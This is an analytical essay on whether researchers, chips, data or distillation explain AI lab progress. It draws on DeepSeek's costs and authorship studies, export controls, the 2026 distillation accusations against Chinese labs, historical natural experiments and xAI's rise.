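V3's training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Many news reports treated this figure as the cost of developing the model, although DeepSeek had stated that it covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments.

It also leaves out staff and the purchase of hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips. If each cost $30,000, the chips would have cost more than $60 million. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. Even at the bottom of that range, the 148 people DeepSeek credits with research and engineering on V3 would cost almost $15 million a year, more than two and a half times as much as the final run. Zegart and Johnston cite outside experts who put the true cost of the company's compute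 at closer to half a billion dollars.

Comparing training compute avoids the problem of prices. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and that OpenAI used perhaps ten times as much, 4 × 10²⁵, to train o1. The o1 figure is speculative and assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute for the additional reasoning training. Epoch AI also thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are overstated.

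### Who built the models

Zegart and Johnston looked up the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five major papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Their update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, adds the papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 of 201 | 145 of 271 |
| Some US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
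| Authors of every paper ("Key Team") | 31 | 31 |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, Key Team | 501 | About 1,200 |

More than half of the authors with known affiliations have never studied or worked outside China. The 80 with some American affiliation have the most citations, averaging 4,108, and most of them now work in China. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) concludes that export controls and investment in computing alone cannot fully meet this challenge, and urges the United States to compete harder for talent.

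The studies are good evidence that a leading Chinese lab can recruit mostly at home, but weaker evidence of how good its people are. DeepSeek's papers credit many people who are not researchers. Of the 197 credited on V3, 30 worked on data annotation and 17 on business and compliance. The group that matters most may be very small. DeepSeek named 18 core contributors to R1, and four of them were also the only core contributors to its 2024 coding model.

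OpenAlex also seems to have mixed up some authors with other people of the same name. It lists DeepSeek staff at Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a cancer centre in Texas. It shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although accounts of his life place his whole career in China. It places Minghua Zhang, one of the highly cited authors with long American experience, at Stony Brook University, where a climate scientist of that name works. Such errors inflate both the number of authors with American ties and their average citations.

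Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more established than the press believed. They compare these researchers with the 265 people listed on OpenAI's o1, who had a median of 338 citations. The Key Team, DeepSeek's 31 most committed people, had a higher median of 501, but the OpenAI figure covers everyone on the list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's, and their average was about a quarter of OpenAI's.

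Citation counts also rise after a lab succeeds. The median for all authors rose 2.7-fold in the 14 months between the two studies, too fast to reflect a matching rise in skill. The update attributes the increase partly to how quickly other researchers took up DeepSeek's 2025 work. Even the first study used data from February 2025, after R1's release and more than a year after DeepSeek's first paper, so someone trying to forecast R1 in 2023 would have seen lower numbers. The update also gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700 instead of 501, so part of the apparent change may come from revisions to the data.

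### Skill as a substitute for chips

Zegart and Johnston claim only that controlling chips is not enough. Many readers of the DeepSeek story have drawn the stronger conclusion that talent can replace chips. If those readers are right, DeepSeek should get much more out of its compute than other labs working at the same time.

R1's tenfold advantage over o1 probably overstates DeepSeek's skill, because V3 came out seven months after GPT-4o and methods improve everywhere in that time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, seven months account for a factor of 1.9. If it grows tenfold a year, they account for a factor of 3.8. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 to 5 for DeepSeek's skill, errors in the guess about o1, and anything DeepSeek learned from OpenAI's example. Even a factor of 2.6 would be a real achievement, but it would not make up for a tenfold shortage of chips.

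What happened after R1 is a further test. DeepSeek's training compute tripled in the 16 months between V3 and V4. At the usual rate of fivefold a year, compute at the frontier would have grown about 8.5-fold, so DeepSeek lost ground by a factor of 2.9. If its methods improved only as fast as everyone else's and effective compute at the frontier grew 15-fold a year, its lag should have increased by

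ln(2.9) / ln(15) ≈ 0.39 years,

or nearly five months. R1 had been at most four months behind o1's preview, and CAISI put V4 eight months behind, so the lag grew by at least four months. By DeepSeek's own tests it grew less, which would mean that the researchers made up for some of the missing compute. The comparison is rough, since R1 and V4 took different tests and the calculation ignores post-training. But it gives little support to the idea that a strong team can hold its position while its relative supply of chips shrinks.

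DeepSeek's results also show how more compute affects what the same people can achieve. It released V4 in two sizes, which the same team built at the same time with nearly the same methods. The table compares both sizes with V3.2, all before post-training.

| | V3.2 | V4 Flash | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | At least 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 65.5 | 68.3 | 73.5 |
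| Factual knowledge (SimpleQA Verified) | 28.3 | 30.1 | 55.2 |
| Long documents (LongBench-V2) | 40.2 | 44.7 | 51.5 |
| Programming (BigCodeBench) | 63.9 | 56.8 | 59.2 |

V4 Flash beats V3.2 on most tests with about 30 percent less compute, which is a fair measure of what the team's better methods and data achieved. V4 Pro used four times as much compute as V4 Flash and improved more, especially on factual knowledge, though V3.2 still beats both at programming. Part of the gain in factual knowledge comes from V4 Pro's greater size, since larger models can store more facts, but a lab needs chips to train and run a larger model.

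### The normal fall in costs

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay that V3 was roughly what one should have expected. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, and he attributed another factor of two to V3 being somewhat weaker than the best American models of the previous year. A cost about eight times lower than theirs would therefore have been on trend. He put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, an eighth of which is close to DeepSeek's $5.6 million.

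Amodei has a stake in this, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he supports export controls. His figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also vague enough to fit a range of conclusions. But the trend he describes is close to the independent estimates of algorithmic progress, and the calculation for R1 and o1 leads to a similar conclusion, that much of DeepSeek's apparent advantage came from training its model later.

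Keeping up with the trend is still impressive for a company less than two years old. The trend is an average over the world's leading labs, and most labs with a few thousand chips have never kept up with it. Amodei's argument counts against the view that DeepSeek's researchers were far better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but they could still have been just as good.

Amodei also cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about a billion dollars. If so, V3's final run took less than 1 percent of the computing time those chips could supply in a year. With 10,000 chips, it would have taken about 3 percent. The rest could go to experiments and to serving users. DeepSeek had fewer chips than OpenAI but far more than almost any university or start-up.

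Lennart Heim, who was then studying computing policy at the research organisation RAND, pointed out that Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that the first version of the controls had allowed. V3 therefore can't show how well a team would do after losing access to good chips. Controls also take effect slowly, because a lab can keep using the chips it has while its rivals buy newer ones. The slow growth in DeepSeek's training compute since V3 fits Heim's argument, though a company may also choose to train smaller models because they are cheaper to run.

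### What export controls did to efficiency

A third explanation is that the controls made DeepSeek efficient by forcing it to economise on compute. Epoch AI thinks this explanation has some merit. A lab with little compute has good reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, while a lab planning an enormous training run tends to keep to proven methods because a failure would be very expensive.

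Some of DeepSeek's engineering clearly responds to the restrictions. V3 sends each token to at most four machines, to limit traffic over the slow links between them, and reserves part of every chip to manage that traffic. DeepSeek continued this work in V4. It calculates that a chip needs only one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster links beyond that bring little benefit. It also developed a method of transferring data while the chips calculate. It tested this on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and reports that ordinary use of the models became 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast.

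The methods that save the most do not depend on the export controls in the same way. Google and Mistral used mixtures of experts even though they could buy any chips they wanted, and every lab gains from using less memory per customer. American developers have also made their models cheaper to use. The NIST evaluation of September 2025 found that one American model cost 35 percent less to run than DeepSeek's V3.1, with similar performance. By the following spring DeepSeek was ahead on cost again, with V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven CAISI benchmarks.

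If scarcity reliably made labs efficient, other Chinese labs should be efficient too. Mertens and colleagues estimate that, for large models, Alibaba and 01.AI got less out of their compute than OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic did. Those estimates are imprecise, but they don't suggest that the controls gave Chinese labs a general advantage in efficiency. A proper test would compare Chinese labs with similar labs elsewhere, before and after October 2022, but this would be hard because few Chinese companies had trained large language models by then.

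The controls also use up talent. An engineer who spends months getting around slow connections cannot spend those months improving the model. And because DeepSeek publishes its methods, American labs can apply them to a much larger stock of chips. So even if the controls led to some of these inventions, they may not have helped China narrow the gap.

### Picking out DeepSeek in 2023

The main count of AI talent available in 2023, MacroPolo's tracker, used papers from the 2022 NeurIPS conference. It ranked China second by where researchers worked and first by where they earned their first degrees. That was a reasonable basis for expecting some Chinese lab to come close to the frontier, but not for predicting which one. DeepSeek didn't exist at the time of the conference and published its first paper in January 2024, so no ranking of institutions by their papers could have included it before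 then.

The universities DeepSeek's authors came from would not have helped much either. Zegart and Johnston found 20 authors with ties to Peking University and 16 with ties to Tsinghua. But Moonshot's founder also studied at Tsinghua, and China's large technology companies recruit at the same few universities. Citation counts would have missed most of the younger staff.

Chips would have been a better clue. In May 2023 the Chinese technology site 36Kr reported that no more than five companies in the country had over 10,000 advanced chips, and that High-Flyer was one of them. That would have narrowed more than a hundred Chinese developers of language models to a short list that included High-Flyer, though few people would have expected a hedge fund to do better than the technology giants on it.

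Studying DeepSeek because it succeeded creates a further problem. Suppose we want to know how much a strong team raises a lab's odds of success. By Bayes' rule,

odds of success with a strong team = overall odds of success × P(strong team | success) / P(strong team | failure).

The Hoover and Stanford studies bear only on the chance that a successful lab has a strong team, which is the numerator of the last fraction. The only team they compare with DeepSeek's is OpenAI's o1 team, which also succeeded. Suppose that 4 of 100 labs succeed and all 4 have strong teams. If 36 of the 96 failures also have strong teams, then 10 percent of labs with strong teams succeed, compared with 4 percent of all labs. If all 96 do, having a strong team doesn't help predict which labs will succeed. A study of only the successful labs would give the same result in both cases.

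The same applies to the finding that over half of DeepSeek's authors never left China. Testing whether recruiting at home contributed to its success would require the same figure for Chinese labs that fell behind. That figure may well be just as high, since 69 percent of top researchers with a Chinese first degree now work in China, and many of them have probably never worked elsewhere.

A comparison within China is better evidence that talent matters. At the beginning of 2025 DeepSeek was ahead of ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba, which almost certainly had more chips. Chips can't explain that lead, so it probably came from the quality of DeepSeek's people, how it organised them or its choice of research directions. But by the end of 2025 Alibaba and Moonshot had models that scored about as well as DeepSeek's on Epoch AI's index. All of these companies draw on the same national pool of researchers,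 so a count of China's researchers could not have predicted the differences between them.

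## Data, copied methods and distillation as other routes to the frontier

Besides its researchers and chips, DeepSeek could have used better data, methods copied from other labs, or the outputs of stronger models as training data to come close to the American leaders. The more these other routes contribute, the less one can infer about two countries' researchers from the gap between the countries' models.

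### The data argument

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former head of Google China, made the best-known case for data in 2018. He did not think China had the better researchers, and he told a conference organised by Asia House that the United States had 11 times as many, but that this no longer mattered much. Fortune (2018) summarised his book as arguing that AI had moved from an age of discovery, in which brilliant researchers had the advantage, to an age of implementation, in which engineers need only be competent and the volume of data is decisive. He told WBUR (2018) that data was the new oil and China would be the new Saudi Arabia. Chinese people ordered ten times as many takeaway meals as Americans and made 50 times as many mobile payments. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* records his forecast that China could overtake the United States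 in business AI in as little as two years.

Lee had in mind systems that each do one job, such as approving loans or routing deliveries. These systems train naturally on records of customers' behaviour, so the largest market has an advantage. A language model needs text about nearly everything, and customer records contain very little of it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained V3's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens of ordinary web pages and e-books. Labs everywhere can collect most of that material, and a lab in Hangzhou can use the American web as easily as the Chinese one. Kevin Xu writes in the newsletter Interconnected that when he visited China's leading labs in 2026, a researcher enthused about Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that labs worldwide use. Xu thinks China has a data advantage in manufacturing but none in frontier models.

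Lee's forecast was about business applications, so the American lead at the frontier doesn't refute it. But forecasters who relied on data in 2018 or on headcounts by place of work in 2025 would have picked China to lead, and so far they would have been wrong.

Data has since become scarce again in post-training, where models learn from worked examples and from practice. American labs pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire software engineers and consultants to write and grade examples. Xu found no comparable industry in China, and one lab there gave up on local suppliers because the quality was poor. Labs also need training environments, which are tasks that a model can practise and a program can check. DeepSeek concluded from its work on R1 that hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute matter more than large-scale human annotation.

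Users' interactions with a company's products are another source of data, and a version of Lee's argument still holds for them. Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from their other businesses, while DeepSeek and Moonshot have much less of it. But this advantage belongs to particular companies, and American technology giants have it too.

A programmer who writes examples for a data supplier improves the models but isn't counted as an AI researcher. Xu expects Chinese suppliers to fill the gap once there is demand, because the business has low margins and few barriers to entry. Until then, labs can get examples from other models. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* compares public datasets for this stage of training. Stanford's Alpaca had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in 2023, and OpenThoughts 3 had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in 2025. The average example therefore grew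 from about 200 tokens to more than 8,000. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at this length for every question, which few experts would do.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

Epoch AI has analysed how a lab might compete with rivals that have ten times its compute, which is roughly the position of many Chinese companies. It considers inventing faster, copying methods and training on a rival's outputs. It judges each route by whether it helps the lab with less compute more than its rivals, since equal gains would leave the tenfold gap unchanged.

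The case for faster invention is that good researchers can work anywhere and that a shortage of compute pushes them to find methods that use less of it. One example is GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. The usual method trains a second large model to estimate how well the first is doing. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to each question and scores each answer against the group's average, so it doesn't need the second model.

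However, inventing methods also takes compute. DeepSeek first tried to teach reasoning by reinforcement learning to models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their scores on its main test, a mathematics contest, hardly improved. The method began to work on models with 32 billion parameters or more, although a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics also improved. A lab that had only enough compute for the small experiments might have dropped one of the most important ideas of recent years. Richer labs can run more such tests and outbid poorer ones for researchers, so Epoch AI suspects that they invent faster, if anything.

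Copying looks more promising. Researchers change jobs, talk to one another and work backwards from what a rival has published. Just learning that something is possible can lead other labs to put serious effort into it. After DeepMind revealed the accuracy of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team that knew only the outlines of the design built a rival within seven months. The team's program scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and used perhaps half the compute. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

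A lab that understands a new method on the day of its release still has to train a model with it. If that takes three months and effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year, the leader's effective compute nearly doubles in the meantime. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't eliminated their need for research compute.

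Rich labs also copy methods, possibly faster than poorer labs do. Epoch AI has heard, though only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced o1's approach within about two weeks of its announcement. Poorer labs make copying easy when they publish their methods. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours on the reinforcement learning and data preparation for R1, about 5 percent of the GPU-hours it had used to train V3, and any American lab with a good base model could repeat the work after reading the paper.

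Distillation is the route that most clearly favours followers, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In its stricter technical sense, the term means training a student model to match the probabilities its teacher assigns to every possible next token. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model, because they see only its text.

### What distillation transfers

DeepSeek ran the best-known distillation experiment, using its own model, R1, as the teacher. It trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on 800,000 examples generated by R1, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token.

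| Model | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
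| 32 billion, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Distillation worked far better than reinforcement learning on the smaller model. DeepSeek put a 32-billion-parameter model through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and that model scored 26 points lower on AIME than a copy trained on R1's answers instead.

The distillation also took little compute. The examples came to about 4 billion tokens, so each pass through them took the 32-billion-parameter student about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a 5,000th of R1's training compute. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) estimates that distilling a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 622 GPU-hours, compared with 1.2 million to train one from scratch. Such comparisons make sense only for a developer who gets the teacher, and usually a trained base model as well, from somebody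 else. Here the base model was Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had already trained.

How closely the student models match R1 depends greatly on the test. The smallest one keeps 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 26 percent on LiveCodeBench. It also beats GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but this doesn't show that a model with 1.5 billion parameters is better in general. Epoch AI calculates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute based on GPQA, and a factor of hundreds or more based on MATH.

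Other experiments also find that harder tasks transfer less well. For *The Distillation Game* (2026), researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on answers from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. On the harder MATH set it reached only 12 to 16 percent, and training on plain questions and answers had already brought it to 11 percent. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found little or no benefit from distillation on several logic tasks, and some student models did worse than before.

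A small student model may lack the capacity to copy its teacher. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher was a system that calls a model between 3 and 85 times per problem. The teacher improved almost every time it made more calls, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters did not improve with it. More examples and longer training didn't close the gap, but a student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. A follower that wants to copy a broad range of skills therefore needs a large model of its own and the chips that such a model requires.

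There is less evidence on how distillation affects broad capability. Olmo 3, an open American model trained using distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the gain from distillation in this case. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from. Human judges preferred the full GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56 percent of the time, but the mini models are much weaker at recalling facts. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation makes a follower's compute several times more effective, which narrows a tenfold compute gap but does not close it.

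The gain from distillation may be shrinking. Nathan Lambert, a developer of Olmo 3, argues in *How distillation is used today* that a rival's outputs mostly help at the start of post-training, when a model first learns a new kind of task. The lab then has to refine the model with a lot of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the compute. Lambert also says that a smaller model is often a better teacher than the strongest one, and that the Olmo and OpenThoughts teams had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers.

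### The dispute of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, also by Lambert, estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot could have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share negligible. That may be too dismissive, since 150,000 is almost a fifth of the number of examples used to teach the Qwen models to reason. But 150,000 exchanges are certainly too few to explain a whole frontier model.

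American officials had long attributed China's rapid progress to distillation. In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of stealing American technology by distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model, to build Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable 5 had been public for only two weeks when K3 came out (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). That might be enough time to add some examples at the end of training, but not to build a model around them. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3.

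On 8 September three US agencies repeated and extended this charge. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.AI). It describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies infer this from the scale of the distillation, which they put at billions of tokens since late 2024. They don't estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. They also list GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1. They may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but then the list doesn't explain how DeepSeek trained the versions that made it famous.

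DeepSeek had partly addressed the charge in its paper on R1. It acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but denied adding such answers on purpose. The denial covers only the base model, not post-training, where distillation is most useful.

Four of the companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, did not immediately respond to the advisory, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technological strength. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the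 state-run Global Times. The ministry also says that American companies have distilled Chinese models. In at least one documented case, described in Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the first stage of post-training its model Inkling. However, Moonshot had released its model openly, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

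OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation at the end of September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026), and Anthropic has since attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese labs. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that none of these disclosures measures how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole.

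Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. It found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In one project, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from o1 into 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Much of this work aims at small, cheap models for particular jobs, so it is weak evidence about the frontier. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap at the frontier, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

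Both sides stand to gain from their own answer, but the second answer is more plausible. Distillation can't explain the savings from DeepSeek's model design, and it can't replace the reinforcement learning that labs have to run themselves. Xu adds that independent labs such as Moonshot and MiniMax distil mainly because they lack data, and that labs inside big technology companies need distillation much less. A convincing test would train the same large model with and without a rival's outputs, and no Chinese lab has published one.

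### Following and leading

Even a moderate gain from distillation has a large effect on the capability lag. Suppose again that methods spread immediately and that effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. If a rival's outputs make a follower's compute go *g* times further, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute is behind by

ln(10 / g) / ln(15) years.

Without distillation, *g* is 1 and the lag is about ten months. If *g* is 3, the lag is just over five months. Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from four months, which corresponds to a *g* of about 4, to eight months, which corresponds to about 1.6. These values are in line with Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold gain.

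The formula gives the same lag whatever the cause of *g*. Researchers who are three times better at saving compute would also cut the lag to about five months, and so would a compute gap of 3.3-fold instead of tenfold. A short lag alone is therefore weak evidence that a country has excellent researchers, and equally weak evidence that it has more chips than customs records indicate. The lag could also change while researchers and chips stayed the same. If American companies withheld their best models, Chinese labs could no longer distill from them, and the lag would probably grow.

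A country still needs talent to follow the frontier closely. Lambert describes working a teacher model's outputs into a training process as a research problem in itself, because the wrong teacher can make the student model worse. Most countries have access to the same American models and the same papers as China, but almost none is within a year of the frontier. A count of researchers may therefore be a better predictor of which countries can follow closely than of which one will lead.

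Leading is harder because no other lab's model can supply the answers yet. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. That isn't strictly true, because a student model sometimes outperforms its teacher, as the 4-billion-parameter model did, and a lab can combine several teachers with its own reinforcement learning. But DeepSeek concluded from its experiments that although distillation is cheap and effective, going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still take stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which require compute.

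The best evidence of whether a country could lead therefore comes from new kinds of tasks, before there are many good outputs to learn from. Lambert's example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics problems, on which American labs are far ahead.

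## Natural experiments: sudden changes in people, money or equipment

Good researchers, chips and money tend to end up at the same labs, so comparing labs or countries at a single date can't separate their effects. A sudden change in one input can, if the others stay put. Economists call this a *natural experiment*: an outside event changes something for some organisations but not for similar ones. They often measure the result as a difference in differences,

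effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where Y is the output of an organisation that the event affected, C is the output of one that it didn't, and 0 and 1 stand for before and after. Subtracting the second bracket removes progress that everyone made, such as gains from methods that spread to all labs. Permanent differences between the two organisations also cancel out.

The comparison is fair only if nothing else important changed at the affected organisation, and if both organisations would have progressed equally without the event. Companies rarely meet the first condition, because a manager with new money buys several things at once. The second often fails too, because a lab that hires heavily after an unusually bad model would probably have recovered somewhat anyway.

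### Lost scientists and lost buildings

The cleanest evidence comes from the universities of Nazi Germany and Austria. From 1933 the regime dismissed scientists, most of them Jewish, and during the war Allied bombers destroyed university buildings. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares science departments that suffered these losses to different degrees. The comparison is informative because neither loss had much to do with how promising a department's research was.

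Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, while losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered it by 0.05. The dismissals still reduced output in the long run, but the bombing did not. Departments that lost star scientists declined much more, so a headcount would have understated the harm.

By these figures, people mattered four times as much as buildings. If the two output elasticities add up to 1, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula, they are 0.8 for people and 0.2 for buildings. Douglas and Verstyuk took the same values from the payrolls of American research organisations. The agreement is partly luck, since the estimates are rounded and cover buildings instead of all equipment, but it suggests that 0.2 is reasonable for equipment in ordinary laboratory science.

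*War and Science in Ukraine*, which Waldinger co-wrote, reports a similar result. Twenty-two percent of Ukraine's top universities had suffered destruction, but the loss of people seemed to be the main reason the country's research output fell.

The Nazi dismissals also show how arriving scientists affect the country that receives them. *German Jewish émigrés and US invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2014) compared the research fields of émigré chemists with those of other German chemists, and found that patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to boom in America anyway, so the study also used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had worked before 1933 to predict where the émigrés would have an effect. It again found a substantial increase.

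Patenting stayed high into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014). Using data on individual inventors, Moser and colleagues found that the émigrés drew new researchers into their fields rather than making established American inventors more productive. A talent measure that counts each émigré as one person would miss most of that effect. Patents measure innovation well in chemistry but not in physics, because émigrés on the Manhattan Project produced classified knowledge that they rarely patented, as the three economists explain in an article for the Cato Institute. Counts of AI papers similarly miss research that is not published.

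Equipment probably matters more in AI. A chemist in 1945 could share a colleague's laboratory until the university repaired the building, and a mathematician needed little more than a library. Once the research was finished, the result no longer depended on the equipment. A language model requires compute for discovering the method, training the model and running it, and the amount needed keeps growing. An AI lab that only replaces its old chips therefore falls behind rivals that keep adding more, whereas a bombed department could catch up by replacing what it had lost.

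Losing a tenth of the buildings is also a much smaller setback than having only a seventh of a rival's compute, so we can infer little about the second from the first, particularly if researchers and equipment are complements. On the other hand, an AI company with enough money can try to hire back the researchers it loses, which German universities could not simply do.

### xAI: money into chips

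Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others, many of whom had worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. In 2024 the company built a data centre called Colossus in a disused factory in Memphis, installing 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in about four months.

The table tracks xAI and Meta on the Epoch Capabilities Index, using Epoch AI's scores and dates. The shortfall is the gap in score between a company's model and the best model available at the time, and the lag is measured against other companies instead of other countries.

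| Model | Released | Score | Best score at the time | Shortfall | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **xAI** | | | | | |
| Grok-2 (updated version) | December 2024 | 130.8 | 142.7 | 12.0 | 3 months |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 139.1 | 142.7 | 3.7 | 2 months |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.1 | 147.1 | 0 | 3 months |
| Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | 154.3 | 155.9 | 1.6 | 2 months |
| Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | 157.9 | 9.0 | 8 months |
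| **Meta** | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | 130.0 | 1.0 | 1 month |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 133.0 | 144.9 | 11.9 | 7 months |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | 157.9 | 3.3 | 4 months |

xAI thus went from nothing to a tie for first place in about two years. Grok 3 took roughly 12 times as much training compute as Grok-2. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten days after Grok 3, with about the same compute and a slightly lower score (137.6), so the young company was using its chips about as well as OpenAI did on that model. It was not the most efficient lab, though. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in the same month and scored 141.8 with less than a tenth of Grok 3's compute, partly because it was a reasoning model.

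xAI's position is similar in a ranking based on human votes. In March 2026 its best model had 1,495 points on the Arena leaderboard, according to Stanford HAI, just behind Anthropic's 1,503 and ahead of Google and OpenAI. The eight-point gap with Anthropic means that voters would prefer xAI's answer in 49 percent of comparisons between the two.

By February 2026 half of xAI's 12 founders had left, and Grok 4.3 Beta, released two months later, was much further behind than Grok 4.20. The scores are too uncertain to connect this to the departures, because the two models' confidence intervals, 148.8 to 161.3 and 146.2 to 155.3, overlap a great deal.

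xAI also recovered quickly. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) put Grok 4.5 at 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for the leader, Claude Fable 5. A month later Grok 4.6 was roughly level with OpenAI's best model on the same index, as Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported. Losing its founders evidently didn't stop the company from improving. But by then Musk had merged xAI into his rocket company SpaceX and agreed to buy the coding company Cursor for $60 billion, which brought in more chips, data and people. These could have made up for the founders' departure.

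Staying at the frontier has proved harder than reaching it. In August Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would "exceed all current models" within weeks. On 10 November he said the next version, Grok 4.8, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He also said Grok 5 might overtake Opus 5.5 within months.

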